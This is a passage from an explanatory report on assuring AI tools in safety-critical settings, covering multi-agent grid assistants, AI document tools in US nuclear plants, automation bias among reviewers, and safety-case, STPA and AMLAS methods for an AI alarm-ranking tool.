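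The model's use of the term "AI" is also a problem. The original game let every player consider every action, and RAND kept this ability only for AI players. The low scores had already appeared in the original version, before anyone had labelled a player as AI, so the simulation is about what happens when many players can make large, sudden changes. A real AI tool might widen the choice of actions and also choose among them more reliably. Testing these advantages separately cannot show whether one would cancel out the other.

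Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, limits on what AI can do, and using it first where mistakes matter less. The simulation supports limiting the size of actions, at least in this model. It did not test human oversight, because none of its players had a person reviewing the AI's choice.

### One assistant or many

The main danger with one assistant and one operator is that the operator accepts bad advice. When many assistants work on a shared network, things can go wrong even if each piece of advice is good and every operator checks it properly.

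Suppose three control rooms each have a line overloaded by 60 MW, and a route between them has 100 MW to spare. Each room's assistant recommends moving 60 MW onto that route. Each operator tests the plan, finds that it works and approves it. Together, the three transfers add 180 MW to a route with room for 100 MW. If all three assistants then react to the new overload by moving their power back, the original lines are overloaded again.

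The same could happen on a railway if two dispatchers each send a delayed train to the last free platform. Track reservations like those in Ließner and colleagues' method deal with this because only one train can hold the reservation. Grid control rooms could share their plans before acting, but only if there is time before they must decide.

Assistants from the same supplier or using the same weather forecast can also be wrong at the same time. This is the same kind of dependence that makes a second human checker less useful.

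Neither the 2021 Grid2Op competition nor the GridOptions test could reveal failures between assistants, because one program controlled the whole grid in the competition and operators took part one at a time in the test. A trial that could detect these failures would have to put several operators on the same simulated network and measure different things from those two.

| What to measure | One assistant, one operator | Many assistants, one network |
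|---|---|---|
| Result | Quality of the operator's decision | Overloads or delays across the whole network, including neighbours |
| Comparison | With and without the tool | No assistants, one, half the control rooms, all of them |
| Errors | How often the operator accepts wrong advice | How often several assistants are wrong at once |
| Actions | Whether the chosen plan works | Whether plans that work separately also work together |
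| Recovery | Time for the operator to correct a mistake | Time for the network to recover, and who has to act |

Trials have to vary the number of AI assistants because a trial with one or two might go very well. In RAND's model, a few AI players improved the grid, and trouble appeared only as more players adopted AI. A company that introduced assistants one control room at a time could see good results for years and reasonably decide to continue.

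Researchers should report the worst runs as well as the average, because one very bad run on a railway or a grid may matter more than many good ones. If 49 of 50 runs each cut delays by 10 minutes per train and the last adds 200 minutes per train, delays still fall by almost six minutes per train on average.

Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) used a simulation with people in several roles in its study of how automatic train operation affects staff such as drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers, though it did not test AI advice. Such sessions are expensive, and a day with six operators on one simulated network produces six sets of decisions but only one result for the network. Researchers could use computer models of operators for most runs if they first measure how often real operators accept bad advice and how quickly they notice a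 neighbouring operator's mistake.

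## AI in American nuclear plants: sorting reports and drafting safety documents

American nuclear plants have taken up AI quickly, mostly to search, sort and write documents. An IEEE Spectrum article of October 2026, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI tools that year and most had accepted. It says the two main products are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write text in reply, and that so far they "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

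### What the plants use

One of the two is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon developed with three industry bodies. The company started in 2023 by downloading about 53 million pages of public NRC documents, according to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). Its software was first used at the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

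NIVA has two parts. The first answers questions in plain language and cites its sources so that users can check them. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* lists these sources as regulations, industry standards and technical reports. The second part searches reports of past incidents by meaning as well as by keyword. Such a search might have led staff at Three Mile Island to the Davis-Besse incident, if a clear report of it had existed and someone had thought to search.

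Atomic Canyon (2026) calls the August launch, which followed a six-month pilot, a "fleetwide deployment". It announced that the tool was now available to plants belonging to the three bodies, not that they all use it.

The other product comes from Nuclearn, whose software sorts staff reports and drafts routine paperwork. The number of plants using it is hard to establish because the figures come from the company and its backers. De Chant (2025), in *Nuclearn gets $10.5M to help the nuclear industry embrace AI*, reports that more than 65 reactors worldwide use it. Spectrum reports more than 65 partners in the United States. *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, by the investor SJF Ventures, reports roughly half the American fleet.

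Some plants also use AI when working on reactor equipment. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *How Applied AI is Extending Nuclear Plant Operations and Capacity* (2026) describes a team going through inspection data at two in the morning during a planned shutdown, with AI supporting the decision. Delaying that job would delay the restart, so the team has a reason to welcome a reassuring result. Another program, ThermalLimits.ai, forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its heat limits. The program's developer and two power companies won an international award for it in 2025, according to American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

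None of these tools moves a control rod or opens a valve. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to stay in charge of running plants for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the Spectrum article.

Software that has no access to the controls can still cause equipment problems if engineers act on its errors. Energy Daily (2025) relays a claim that Nuclearn's language model took under four hours to solve a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a Texas plant, the kind of emergency pump that closed valves had blocked at Three Mile Island. If the engineers had accepted a wrong answer from the model, they would have believed that a faulty safety pump was repaired. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA and planned to start a pilot by the end of 2026. Enlit World's *New AI tool could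 change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes research at Argonne that goes further, using generative AI to present a diagnosis to operators.

### Why sorting reports is a form of monitoring

Anyone at a plant who notices a defect or anomaly can file a condition report. The report goes into the plant's corrective action programme, which tracks each problem until it is resolved. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor* says a plant typically generates 10,000 or more reports a year, covering everything from cracked pavement to conditions that may be unsafe. A team of senior staff reads them and decides how urgent each one is and who should handle it.

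Sorting reports is a form of monitoring, even though it involves no sensor. Suppose a technician writes that a cooling pump sounds rougher than it did last month. If the report is classed as high priority, an engineer inspects the pump that week. If it is classed as low priority, it joins the routine repairs, and the worn bearing may stay undiscovered until the pump fails a test or fails when the plant needs it. The classification works like an alarm limit, so a report classed too low is like an alarm that did not sound. Sorting can also separate related reports. Three small leaks may each be trivial, but an engineer who saw all three might suspect corrosion.

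People do this job imperfectly. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, says the outcome may depend on who reads the report and how experienced they are. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* estimates that the work costs the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An AI tool could well be an improvement, since it doesn't get tired.

Tools for sorting plant reports learn from old reports and the categories staff assigned to those reports. Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%*, an engineering company's account of its own product, describes a model trained this way to recognise failures of high safety significance. Idaho National Laboratory's *MIRACLE*, a similar tool, gives a confidence score for whether a report describes a "condition adverse to quality", the regulatory term for a problem the plant must correct.

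A model trained on past decisions will also learn the mistakes in them. If the staff at Three Mile Island had filed a report on the hot drain pipe each week and marked it as minor, a model trained on those reports would probably have marked the next one as minor too. A test that compared the model's answers with the staff's classifications would have counted that as correct.

### What 99.95 per cent accuracy can hide

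SJF Ventures reports that in one case, two Nuclearn tools automatically processed 87 per cent of more than 38,000 condition reports. It says this saved engineers over 5,600 hours, or about ten minutes per automated report, with 99.95 per cent accuracy in "regulatory-critical decision support". These figures come from an investor, and it is unclear which decisions the accuracy figure covers. The 87 per cent share is also well above the level assumed in an estimate on Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* page, where the software screens about half of all reports. Reaching the higher share probably means automating less obvious cases.

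The following illustration takes the 38,000 and the 87 per cent from that case and adds two invented figures. Eighty-seven per cent of 38,000 is 33,060 reports. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of these matter for safety, which makes about 165, and that the tool puts 2 per cent of the 165 in too low a class. Then

33,060 × 0.005 × 0.02 ≈ 3.3

so about three important reports end up among the routine ones. This barely affects overall accuracy, because the other 32,895 or so reports are unimportant and mostly easy.

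| How the tool behaves | Important reports missed, out of 165 | Unimportant reports marked important | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 2% of important reports | 3 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Misses 10% of important reports | 17 | 0 | 99.95% |
| Misses none, raises some false alarms | 0 | 17 | 99.95% |
| Marks every report unimportant | 165 | 0 | 99.5% |

A program that is 99.95 per cent accurate could therefore miss none of the important reports or one in ten of them. One that marked every report as routine would still score 99.5 per cent.

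Rereading a random sample of the reports that the tool marked as routine is a poor way to find three misses among nearly 33,000. A sample of 1,000 has about a 9 per cent chance of containing at least one. For a 95 per cent chance, engineers would have to reread about 21,000 reports, which would take more than half of the time they had saved.

A sample of only important reports would reveal far more. Engineers could collect 300 old reports known to be important, keep them out of the training data, and run them through the tool. With a miss rate of 2 per cent, the tool would miss about six, and with 10 per cent about thirty. The reports have to be chosen by people who read them without seeing the tool's answer, or found by tracing equipment failures back to earlier reports. If engineers used reports that the tool had flagged, it would appear to miss none. Confidence scores are of limited help,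 because rereading the doubtful cases will not find a report that the tool confidently misclassified.

Three misses may still be fewer than people would make. If a busy screening team overlooked 5 per cent of the 165, it would miss about eight. To find out whether the tool is safer than its staff, a plant has to test both on the same 300 reports. A missed report delays the response but doesn't necessarily cause an accident, since somebody may report the same pump again next month. But if the tool consistently misclassifies a certain kind of fault, it will probably misclassify the second report too.

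### A licence application in a day

To build a reactor in the United States, a company normally has to convince the NRC in writing that the design is safe. In March 2026 the Energy Department announced a test of how far AI could speed this up. According to Smith (2026), in *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing*, the team used Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, to turn an existing safety analysis for a high-temperature gas reactor into a 208-page document in the form of an NRC licence application. The tool also listed missing information. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that this took one day, compared with the four to six weeks a team would usually need.

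The day covers only the drafting. A specialist then checked the document for accuracy, grammar and technical depth and found that it met professional standards, according to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient*. At ten minutes a page, a careful reading of 208 pages takes about 35 hours, or most of a working week. The time saved is still large, but the amount depends on how carefully someone reads the draft.

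TerraPower is building its Natrium reactor in Wyoming. Its founder, Bill Gates, said in October 2026 that the company uses AI to check plans and designs and to help with paperwork such as NRC permits. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) quotes Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory, who uses AI every day, as saying that it gets you "between 70 and 90% of the way there". He added that the expert has to examine the result and is ultimately responsible for it.

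### The dispute over AI-drafted safety documents

Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra object to this use of AI. *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), their report for the AI Now Institute, describes it as part of a wider push to weaken nuclear regulation for the benefit of AI companies. Those companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt at most and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Khlaaf and Guerra object to the drafting itself because licensing documents are meant to record the work of finding out whether a reactor is safe, and a language model can write a convincing record of reasoning that nobody has done.

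In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Nuclearn co-founder Jerrold Vincent recalls reviewers sending a procedure back five times because a citation was one character off. He concluded that most of the work "wasn't technical, it was matching patterns".

Vincent is surely right about the citation, and having an engineer spend an afternoon correcting it makes nobody safer. The Energy Department's test was also a fairly mild case, because experts had already done the safety analysis and the tool only had to rearrange it. But matching can be technical too. The QRISK2 error in British surgeries was partly an error in matching two sets of diagnosis codes. If a draft cites a fuel test at 1,500°C as evidence that the fuel meets a requirement covering 1,600°C, the test doesn't support that claim, even though every number on the page is correct.

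Industry and government reply that experts review every output. The Energy Department says experts design and validate while AI speeds up the drafting. Nicholas Buggs, a technology official at the NRC, said in March 2026 that experts are there "the whole time" during AI work and are "always validating". These statements answer the charge that nobody is checking, but they do not establish how many errors the experts find. That matters because if 10 to 30 per cent of a draft needs more work, as Harter estimates, the weak passages will be unmarked and will read as smoothly as the rest.

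### How well will the experts check?

In the conference paper *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Adam Stein (2026) argues that the important question is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" He works at the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours the technology, so he is not looking for reasons to oppose nuclear power.

He answers that reviewers may gradually stop catching errors without noticing the change. After months of good drafts, they get used to the tool being right and begin to take it as evidence that nothing is wrong when the tool flags nothing. On this view, the most dangerous tool is one that is reliable enough for people to trust but still occasionally wrong. A long, dense submission also gives reviewers a strong incentive to rely on the summary. Staff lose practice at routine checks, as Bainbridge feared operators would. And when several people sign off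 a document, each may assume that another has compared it with the evidence.

Stein acknowledges that he has very little direct evidence of this happening in nuclear review, because few regulators use AI on a large scale yet. He relies on evidence of automation bias in other fields, mainly medicine, aviation and missile defence, where people typically had seconds or minutes to decide. A licence review can take months and has several layers, and staff have to justify their conclusions in writing. Stein accepts that this helps. The paper gives good reasons to test the reviewers, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

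In experiments he cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag, which weakens the industry's argument that more reviewers will solve the problem. The experiments also found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors, while merely following a procedure did not reduce errors in the same way. Harter's insistence that the expert is responsible is therefore more reassuring than a rule that somebody must sign each page.

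Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch, because reviewers have no sentence to check. This was already true of documents written by people. On the Cambrian line, human reviewers approved written requirements that left out the display's need for its own separate source of information. AI drafting could make such gaps more common if nobody has to think through the design to write about it. It could also make them rarer, since Gordian did list missing information. But that list covers only the gaps the tool detected, and a reviewer who starts from it may not look for others.

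A regulator could measure the quality of review by planting errors. Suppose an engineer hides 20 mistakes in a draft, and the reviewers find 17 of them along with 34 genuine mistakes. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they catch 85 per cent of each, so there were about 40 genuine mistakes and about six remain. For the estimate to be reliable, the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and they should include omissions. Repeating the test after a year would show whether the reviewers had become less careful. The test would be even more useful if the NRC also used AI to read what companies had drafted with AI, because two similar models could overlook the same mistake.

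### AI at the controls

The Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a plan that comes close to letting an AI run a reactor, ten months after De Chant wrote in September 2025 that "no one is proposing" to do so. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) describes the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES) as having five layers of AI, which cover data, models of the reactor's physics, control of the physical system, coordination between AI agents, and "continuous evolution".

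ADANES is a proposal named after an unusual kind of reactor, in which a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to a core that cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Switching off the accelerator stops the reaction, which would limit some of the damage a bad controller could do, but the fuel would still need cooling afterwards, as it did at Three Mile Island. The fifth layer is harder to reconcile with safety testing because, if the software keeps changing, engineers have to decide how much of the old evidence still applies to the new version.

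Errors in control also appear sooner than errors in documents. If a controller raises the power too far, the instruments show it almost at once and an automatic shutdown can respond, but a person may not have time to step in. People have days or months to find a mistake in a condition report or a licence application, but if they miss a wrong assumption in a licence document, it can remain there for as long as the plant runs.

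American engineers have tested automatic control too, on a much smaller scale. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a team at Purdue University in Indiana had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. The article's summary does not attribute the adjustments to AI, and a conventional controller with fixed rules can also adjust a reactor's power, so the test should not count as a case of AI running a reactor.

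## The evidence needed: a calculator and an AI alarm tool compared

Engineers can test a simple risk calculator completely, but they can test an AI tool for a control room only in part, so they need other evidence that the tool is safe. Two invented systems illustrate the difference. The calculator applies a published formula to the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about a patient and gives one percentage. The AI tool is for a power plant where a crew of three watches 300 alarms, each either on or off. A model trained on the plant's old alarm records ranks the alarms that are on, and a shared screen shows the top five. Operators can see the rest with one click. As in the earlier example, a tank supplies the cooling water. A separate automatic system shuts the plant down if the water falls too low.

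### Counting the cases

Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. A computer can run them all in less than a second and compare each result with the published formula. If all 1,024 match, the program applies the formula correctly. The program must also receive the correct answers to the questions, and QRISK2 went wrong at this step in SystmOne.

The 300 alarms have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the universe began would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶. Many combinations can never happen (a tank can't be too full and too empty at once, for example), but nobody can list all the ones that can. The order and timing of the alarms also matter, which adds cases. Engineers therefore have to test a sample.

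They also have no agreed set of correct answers to be tested against, because two experienced operators may disagree about which of five alarms should come first. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the British nuclear regulator, gives this lack of a specification as one reason why what testing can achieve is limited.

The obvious sample is the plant's own records, but these contain only a small share of the possible rare combinations. Suppose each alarm is on for one day a year, and the alarms are unrelated. Any particular pair will coincide about once in 365 years, so ten years of records have less than a 3 per cent chance of including it. But 300 alarms make 44,850 pairs, so the tool will receive about 123 coinciding pairs every year, nearly all of them for the first time.

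Changed conditions are a separate problem that a bigger sample of old records does not solve. Suppose the low-level alarm on the tank used to be rare and nearly always needed action, so the model learned to put it first. Engineers then raise the alarm limit, and the alarm goes off every day. The tool keeps putting it first, ahead of alarms that matter more, even though it would still give the right result in every test on the old records.

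### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose the tool has an unknown probability *p* of failing in an alarm flood, where failing means leaving an urgent alarm out of the top five. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p*, engineers can look for the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

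(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true failure probability were above this bound, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in 20, which is what "95 per cent confidence" usually means. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
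| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

A claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 floods therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails and the engineers leave the tool unchanged, the claim needs about 47,000 tests in total. If they repair the fault, they have a new version and should start counting again.

The formula requires independent tests, so 300 recorded alarm floods replayed 100 times each with small changes provide much weaker evidence than 30,000 different floods. The tests must also resemble the floods that the tool will face, in the same proportions, and the tool and the plant must stay the same after testing. Someone also has to recognise every failure, which is difficult without knowing the correct answers.

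Engineers can replay 30,000 simulated floods automatically, but they cannot do the same with crews. If 20 crews use the tool in a simulator and all respond in time, that supports only the claim that crews fail less than about 14 per cent of the time. A plant may have only six crews, and if all six succeed, that figure rises to 39 per cent. Testing each crew five times does not make 30 independent tests, because the crews learn from each session. Crews at one plant also share the same training, so even their first sessions are not fully independent.

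Crew trials are much better at exposing a bad design. If a display misleads half of all crews, the chance that six crews all avoid the mistake is one in 64. At Halden, seven crews were enough to expose the false valve indicator. A company should therefore use crew trials to find serious problems and compare designs, and get its evidence about very rare failures elsewhere.

The guidance that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives British nuclear inspectors is consistent with this. According to *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), a reliability figure for an alarm system should include the operator's response as well as the equipment. A plant should support the figure with results from a comparable system or, if the system is novel, with alarm-handling trials. ONR also expects plants to follow the EEMUA 191 guide, which limits how much risk reduction they can claim for alarms.

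### Applying STPA to the alarm tool

Before testing, engineers need to know which failures to look for. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis based on control loops, in which a controller acts on something and receives information back. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats accidents as control problems that may occur even when every component works as designed.

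The analysis begins with the losses to prevent, such as injuries or damage to the plant, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "the plant runs with too little cooling water". A failure of the alarm tool is one possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself.

Next, the engineers draw the control structure. At the alarm plant, the crew controls the pumps and valves. Sensors measure the result, the alarm system compares the readings with limits, and the tool selects which alarms the crew sees first. The tool doesn't operate the valves, but it controls what the screen shows, so engineers can treat "display this alarm in the top five" as its control action. A control action can be unsafe in four ways.

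| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool does not display an alarm that the crew needs | The low-level alarm is missing while the tank drains | Six alarms are urgent, but the screen has five places | The screen must show every urgent alarm, however many there are |
| The tool displays an alarm that does harm | A pump under repair takes first place | The tool has no maintenance data | The tool must not rank equipment that is out of service above urgent alarms |
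| The tool displays an alarm too early, too late or in the wrong order | The low-level alarm appears after the last moment to start the backup pump | Ranking slows down during a flood | The tool must update the ranking within two seconds, even with all 300 alarms on |
| The tool displays an alarm too briefly or for too long | The low-level alarm vanishes when the water splashes against the sensor | The model treats a brief rise as a recovery | An urgent alarm must stay on the screen until the level has been safe for a minute |

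The engineers get most of these requirements by reversing the unsafe action. The cause in the first row is a good reason to do the analysis before the testing. If the tests measured only how well the tool chose the top five alarms, the tool could pass every test and still leave out a sixth urgent alarm.

Analysts look for causes by working backwards from the unsafe action. A controller may have received wrong information, misread correct information, or received information late or never. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes. If the wheels lock while the aircraft is still moving, the sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero, and the controller may treat the aircraft as having stopped. An alarm model could make the same kind of error if a level sensor stuck at a normal reading.

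Engineers also need to consider correct actions that have no effect. For example, the tool may rank the alarms perfectly while the screen is frozen. A regular test alarm would reveal this kind of failure, as it would have at FirstEnergy.

The same method covers the crew. The operators' control action is to start the backup pump, and they may not start it because nothing in the top five suggests a leak. They may also see the alarm and each assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The *STPA Handbook* warns that this can happen when several controllers share one process. A simple requirement is that the screen show who has taken responsibility for each urgent alarm.

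The analysis is much shorter for the calculator. The program may give no score, give a wrong one, give the score after the doctor has decided, or leave an old score on the screen after the patient's record has changed. Only the wrong score concerns the formula, so even if the calculator passes all 1,024 tests, someone still has to check how the record system displays its result.

STPA assumes the worst case, so analysts include an unsafe action even if another safeguard would probably catch it. The method therefore gives no probability of an accident. The *STPA Handbook* says the four categories are provably complete, but analysts may still miss situations in which an action is unsafe. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to describe causes, partly to help reviewers find gaps. This should help, although reviewers will still struggle to notice a cause that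 nobody on the team knows about.

### A short safety case for the alarm tool

The results can now go into a safety case. The main claim is that the alarm tool is acceptably safe for ranking the current 300 alarms in this control room, with a crew of three. Here, "acceptably safe" means that crews respond at least as well as they did with the old alarm list, and that a failure of the tool cannot cause a serious accident by itself. The results in the table are invented.

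| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tool keeps urgent alarms on the screen | No misses in 30,000 simulated floods | The simulator may leave out combinations that occur in real accidents |
| Crews respond at least as well as before | 29 crews with the tool all responded in time, compared with 27 of 29 with the old list | The trial could have missed a small deterioration |
| Crews notice a wrong ranking | In a separate test, all 29 crews opened the full list in time | They knew they were in a trial and may have been unusually careful |
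| The crew can manage without the tool | The old list appeared within two seconds whenever engineers stopped the tool | Operators may lose practice with the old list |
| A serious accident needs another failure too | The shutdown system has its own sensors, power and software | One maintenance error could disable both |

The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the main claim. If the tool usually ranks alarms correctly, crews catch most of its errors, and the shutdown system covers most of what they miss, then a serious accident should be very unlikely. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to its evidence and puts the assumptions beside the claim.

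The column of doubts is useful only if someone acts on it. Engineers can test the tool on records of real accidents at similar plants, and managers can have crews use the old list for one shift a week. Another response is to restrict the tool's use, for example by switching it off during major maintenance. The doubt about unknown combinations will remain, and a manager has to decide whether the independent shutdown system makes that doubt acceptable.

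The crew's part of the case needs a human reliability analysis. *Hazard Analysis of Interactive Systems* (Hussey and Atchison, 2000) points out that if the analysis assumes certain training or working conditions, the company has to show that these will last as long as the system does. A case that relies on three operators no longer holds if the company later cuts the night shift to two.

A safety case for the calculator could fit on half a page. It would contain three claims: that the program matches the formula in all 1,024 cases, which can be shown without statistics; that the record system supplies the right answers; and that doctors use the score only for suitable patients.

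### What AMLAS adds for the trained model

"No misses in 30,000 simulated floods" shows little about how engineers built the model or chose the floods. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for collecting that evidence. Its six stages cover the model's role in the system, its safety requirements, its data, its training, its verification and its deployment. The whole process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a model that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake.

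Turning a safety requirement into something engineers can measure is one of the harder steps. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. They require the car to detect a sign correctly in 95 per cent of video frames when it is within 80 metres. They then choose a score that the model must reach, including in rain, fog and glare.

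For the alarm tool, the safety requirement might be that the crew sees the low-level alarm in time to start the backup pump. The model's requirement could be to put that alarm on the screen within two seconds in 99.9 per cent of test floods in which the tank is draining, even with three sensors missing. But if the backup pump needs ten minutes to start and the tank empties in nine, the tool can meet the model's requirement and still be useless. AMLAS assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole system got the safety requirement right.

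Repeated chances to get the answer right can also give false comfort. A car that misses a sign in 5 per cent of frames would miss three frames in a row only once in 8,000 attempts if the errors were independent. But fog that hides the sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next. An alarm tool that updates its ranking every second has the same problem, because whatever caused the first error is usually still there.

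AMLAS also requires evidence about the data, which Paterson and colleagues assess for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In their example, photographs from Germany include road signs that do not exist in Britain, so engineers have to remove them. Records from another power plant with different pumps would need similar treatment. To check accuracy, two operators could separately decide which old alarms were urgent, then discuss their disagreements. The records should contain enough serious floods and cover night shifts and start-ups as well as routine daytime operation.

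The final tests must use data that the developers have not seen. Paterson and colleagues recommend including more difficult cases than the model would normally receive, because these are the most likely to expose a weakness. But the 3/*n* formula applies only if the test floods are typical, so the engineers need two sets, a typical one for estimating the failure rate and a difficult one for finding faults.

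For some models, engineers can also prove mathematically that a small change in the input will not change the output. For example, they might prove that an error of half a degree in any temperature reading never removes an urgent alarm from the screen. Such a proof covers every reading in the stated range, which no sample can do. However, the calculations are too demanding for many of the large models industry uses, and a proof about small errors does not help if a sensor is wrong by 50 degrees.

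AMLAS is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before use, and Paterson and colleagues say it is not primarily about large language models. It covers only the trained model, so the pumps, the shutdown system and the crew need separate evidence. Better methods may still leave a gap between AI and conventional equipment. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, propose several extensions to existing safety methods, but claim only that together they "may go some way" towards closing it.

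### Independent protection and safe fallback

Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, and an example shows why. Suppose the plant's shutdown system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers can support that claim with about 3,000 tests without a failure, which is realistic for simple equipment. If crews with the tool fail no more than 10 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of failure are independent, both will fail together no more than about once in 10,000 demands. Supporting the 10 per cent figure takes 29 crew trials without a failure, instead of the 30,000 needed if the crews alone had to meet the 1-in-10,000 limit.

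It matters a great deal whether the tool and the shutdown system fail independently. Suppose both used the same level sensor, and it was stuck at a normal reading in one flood out of 200. The crew would see no low-level alarm, and the plant would not shut down. This common-cause failure alone would be 50 times as frequent as the one in 10,000 the engineers had claimed.

Engineers can also protect the most important alarms from errors in the ranking. Many British nuclear control rooms show their most important alarms on a panel of lights in fixed positions, so operators can recognise a problem from the pattern. ONR considers it good practice to reproduce these panels on dedicated screens in fully digital rooms. If the power plant put 12 alarms on such a panel and controlled it with a small fixed program, the program would have 4,096 possible combinations of inputs. Engineers could test all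 of them, as they did with the calculator, and errors in the trained model could not hide any of the 12 alarms. Hawkins and colleagues accept that conventional safeguards like this can reduce what engineers have to prove about the model.

When the tool stops working, the safest response is to return to the old list and tell the crew. ONR says a failure of a tool like this should not directly endanger safety, and that operators should not have to respond quickly. The tool should also give a clear warning when its performance is no longer acceptable, for example because 20 sensors have stopped sending data.

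A fallback that nobody has used for two years may not work well. The weekly shift with the old list keeps operators in practice and lets the company regularly compare how they perform with and without the tool. Crews also need instructions for switching the tool back on, because its first rankings may be wrong if it has missed the last ten minutes of data.

### Validation with full crews

Testing the tool with one operator at a desk cannot show how a crew will use it. ONR says it is not acceptable to test the displays in isolation from the other people and activities in a control centre. In a realistic trial, all three operators would work in a simulator with their supervisor, answer telephone calls and follow their usual procedures while alarms arrived. Some crews would use the tool and others the old list.

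The trial should include a correct ranking, a wrong one and a complete loss of the tool. It should also include a case where the tool is right but one operator disagrees, because a crew can lose time arguing with a correct recommendation. Researchers should record how long the crew took to act, whether anyone checked the full list, and what the operators thought of the tool.

About 20 crews per group would probably be enough to detect a large improvement, such as a fall in failures from 50 to 10 per cent. Detecting a fall from 10 to 5 per cent would take more than 400 crews per group. A trial that finds "no significant difference" is therefore poor evidence that the tool is as safe as the old list.

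Companies may also hope the tool will free an operator for other work. ONR wants evidence that the workload has fallen before a plant gives an operator new duties, because those duties can become the operator's main concern. A trial with three operators is not evidence about a crew of two, or about a crew of three in which one spends most of the shift on maintenance paperwork.

### Updates and monitoring in use

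A test result applies to one version of the tool. A model that keeps learning from each shift could change every day, and Adelard says engineers would have to show that every possible change was safe, which is probably infeasible. The company should therefore use a fixed model and install updates only after testing them.

After an update, engineers can rerun all 30,000 simulated floods overnight. They should check individual results as well as the total, because a new version that corrects 50 errors may introduce five new ones. If the rankings or the screen change noticeably, the company should repeat at least some of the crew trials. It should keep the previous version ready in case the new one causes problems.

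Changes to the plant can also make the evidence for the AI tool out of date, even if the model stays the same. One extra alarm doubles the number of possible alarm combinations, and a different pump can make old patterns misleading. A simple change-control rule is to check whether the evidence still applies before adding an alarm, moving a limit or replacing a sensor. The calculator needs the same rule for changes to its formula and diagnosis codes, but engineers can rerun all its tests.

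Monitoring in use can reveal problems that the tests missed, but it takes a long time to prove that failures are rare. If the plant has 20 alarm floods a year, a first year without a failure supports only the same 14 per cent bound as 20 crews. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take about 15 years without a failure, and the plant and the tool would almost certainly change in that time.

Changes in behaviour appear sooner. Suppose crews opened the full list in 60 per cent of alarm floods when the tool was new, but in only 10 per cent a year later. They may have learned when the extra check is unnecessary, or they may have developed automation bias. Another simulator session in which the tool ranks alarms wrongly would help to distinguish the two. The company should also record every urgent alarm that the tool left off the screen, including those that an operator noticed in time.

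### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

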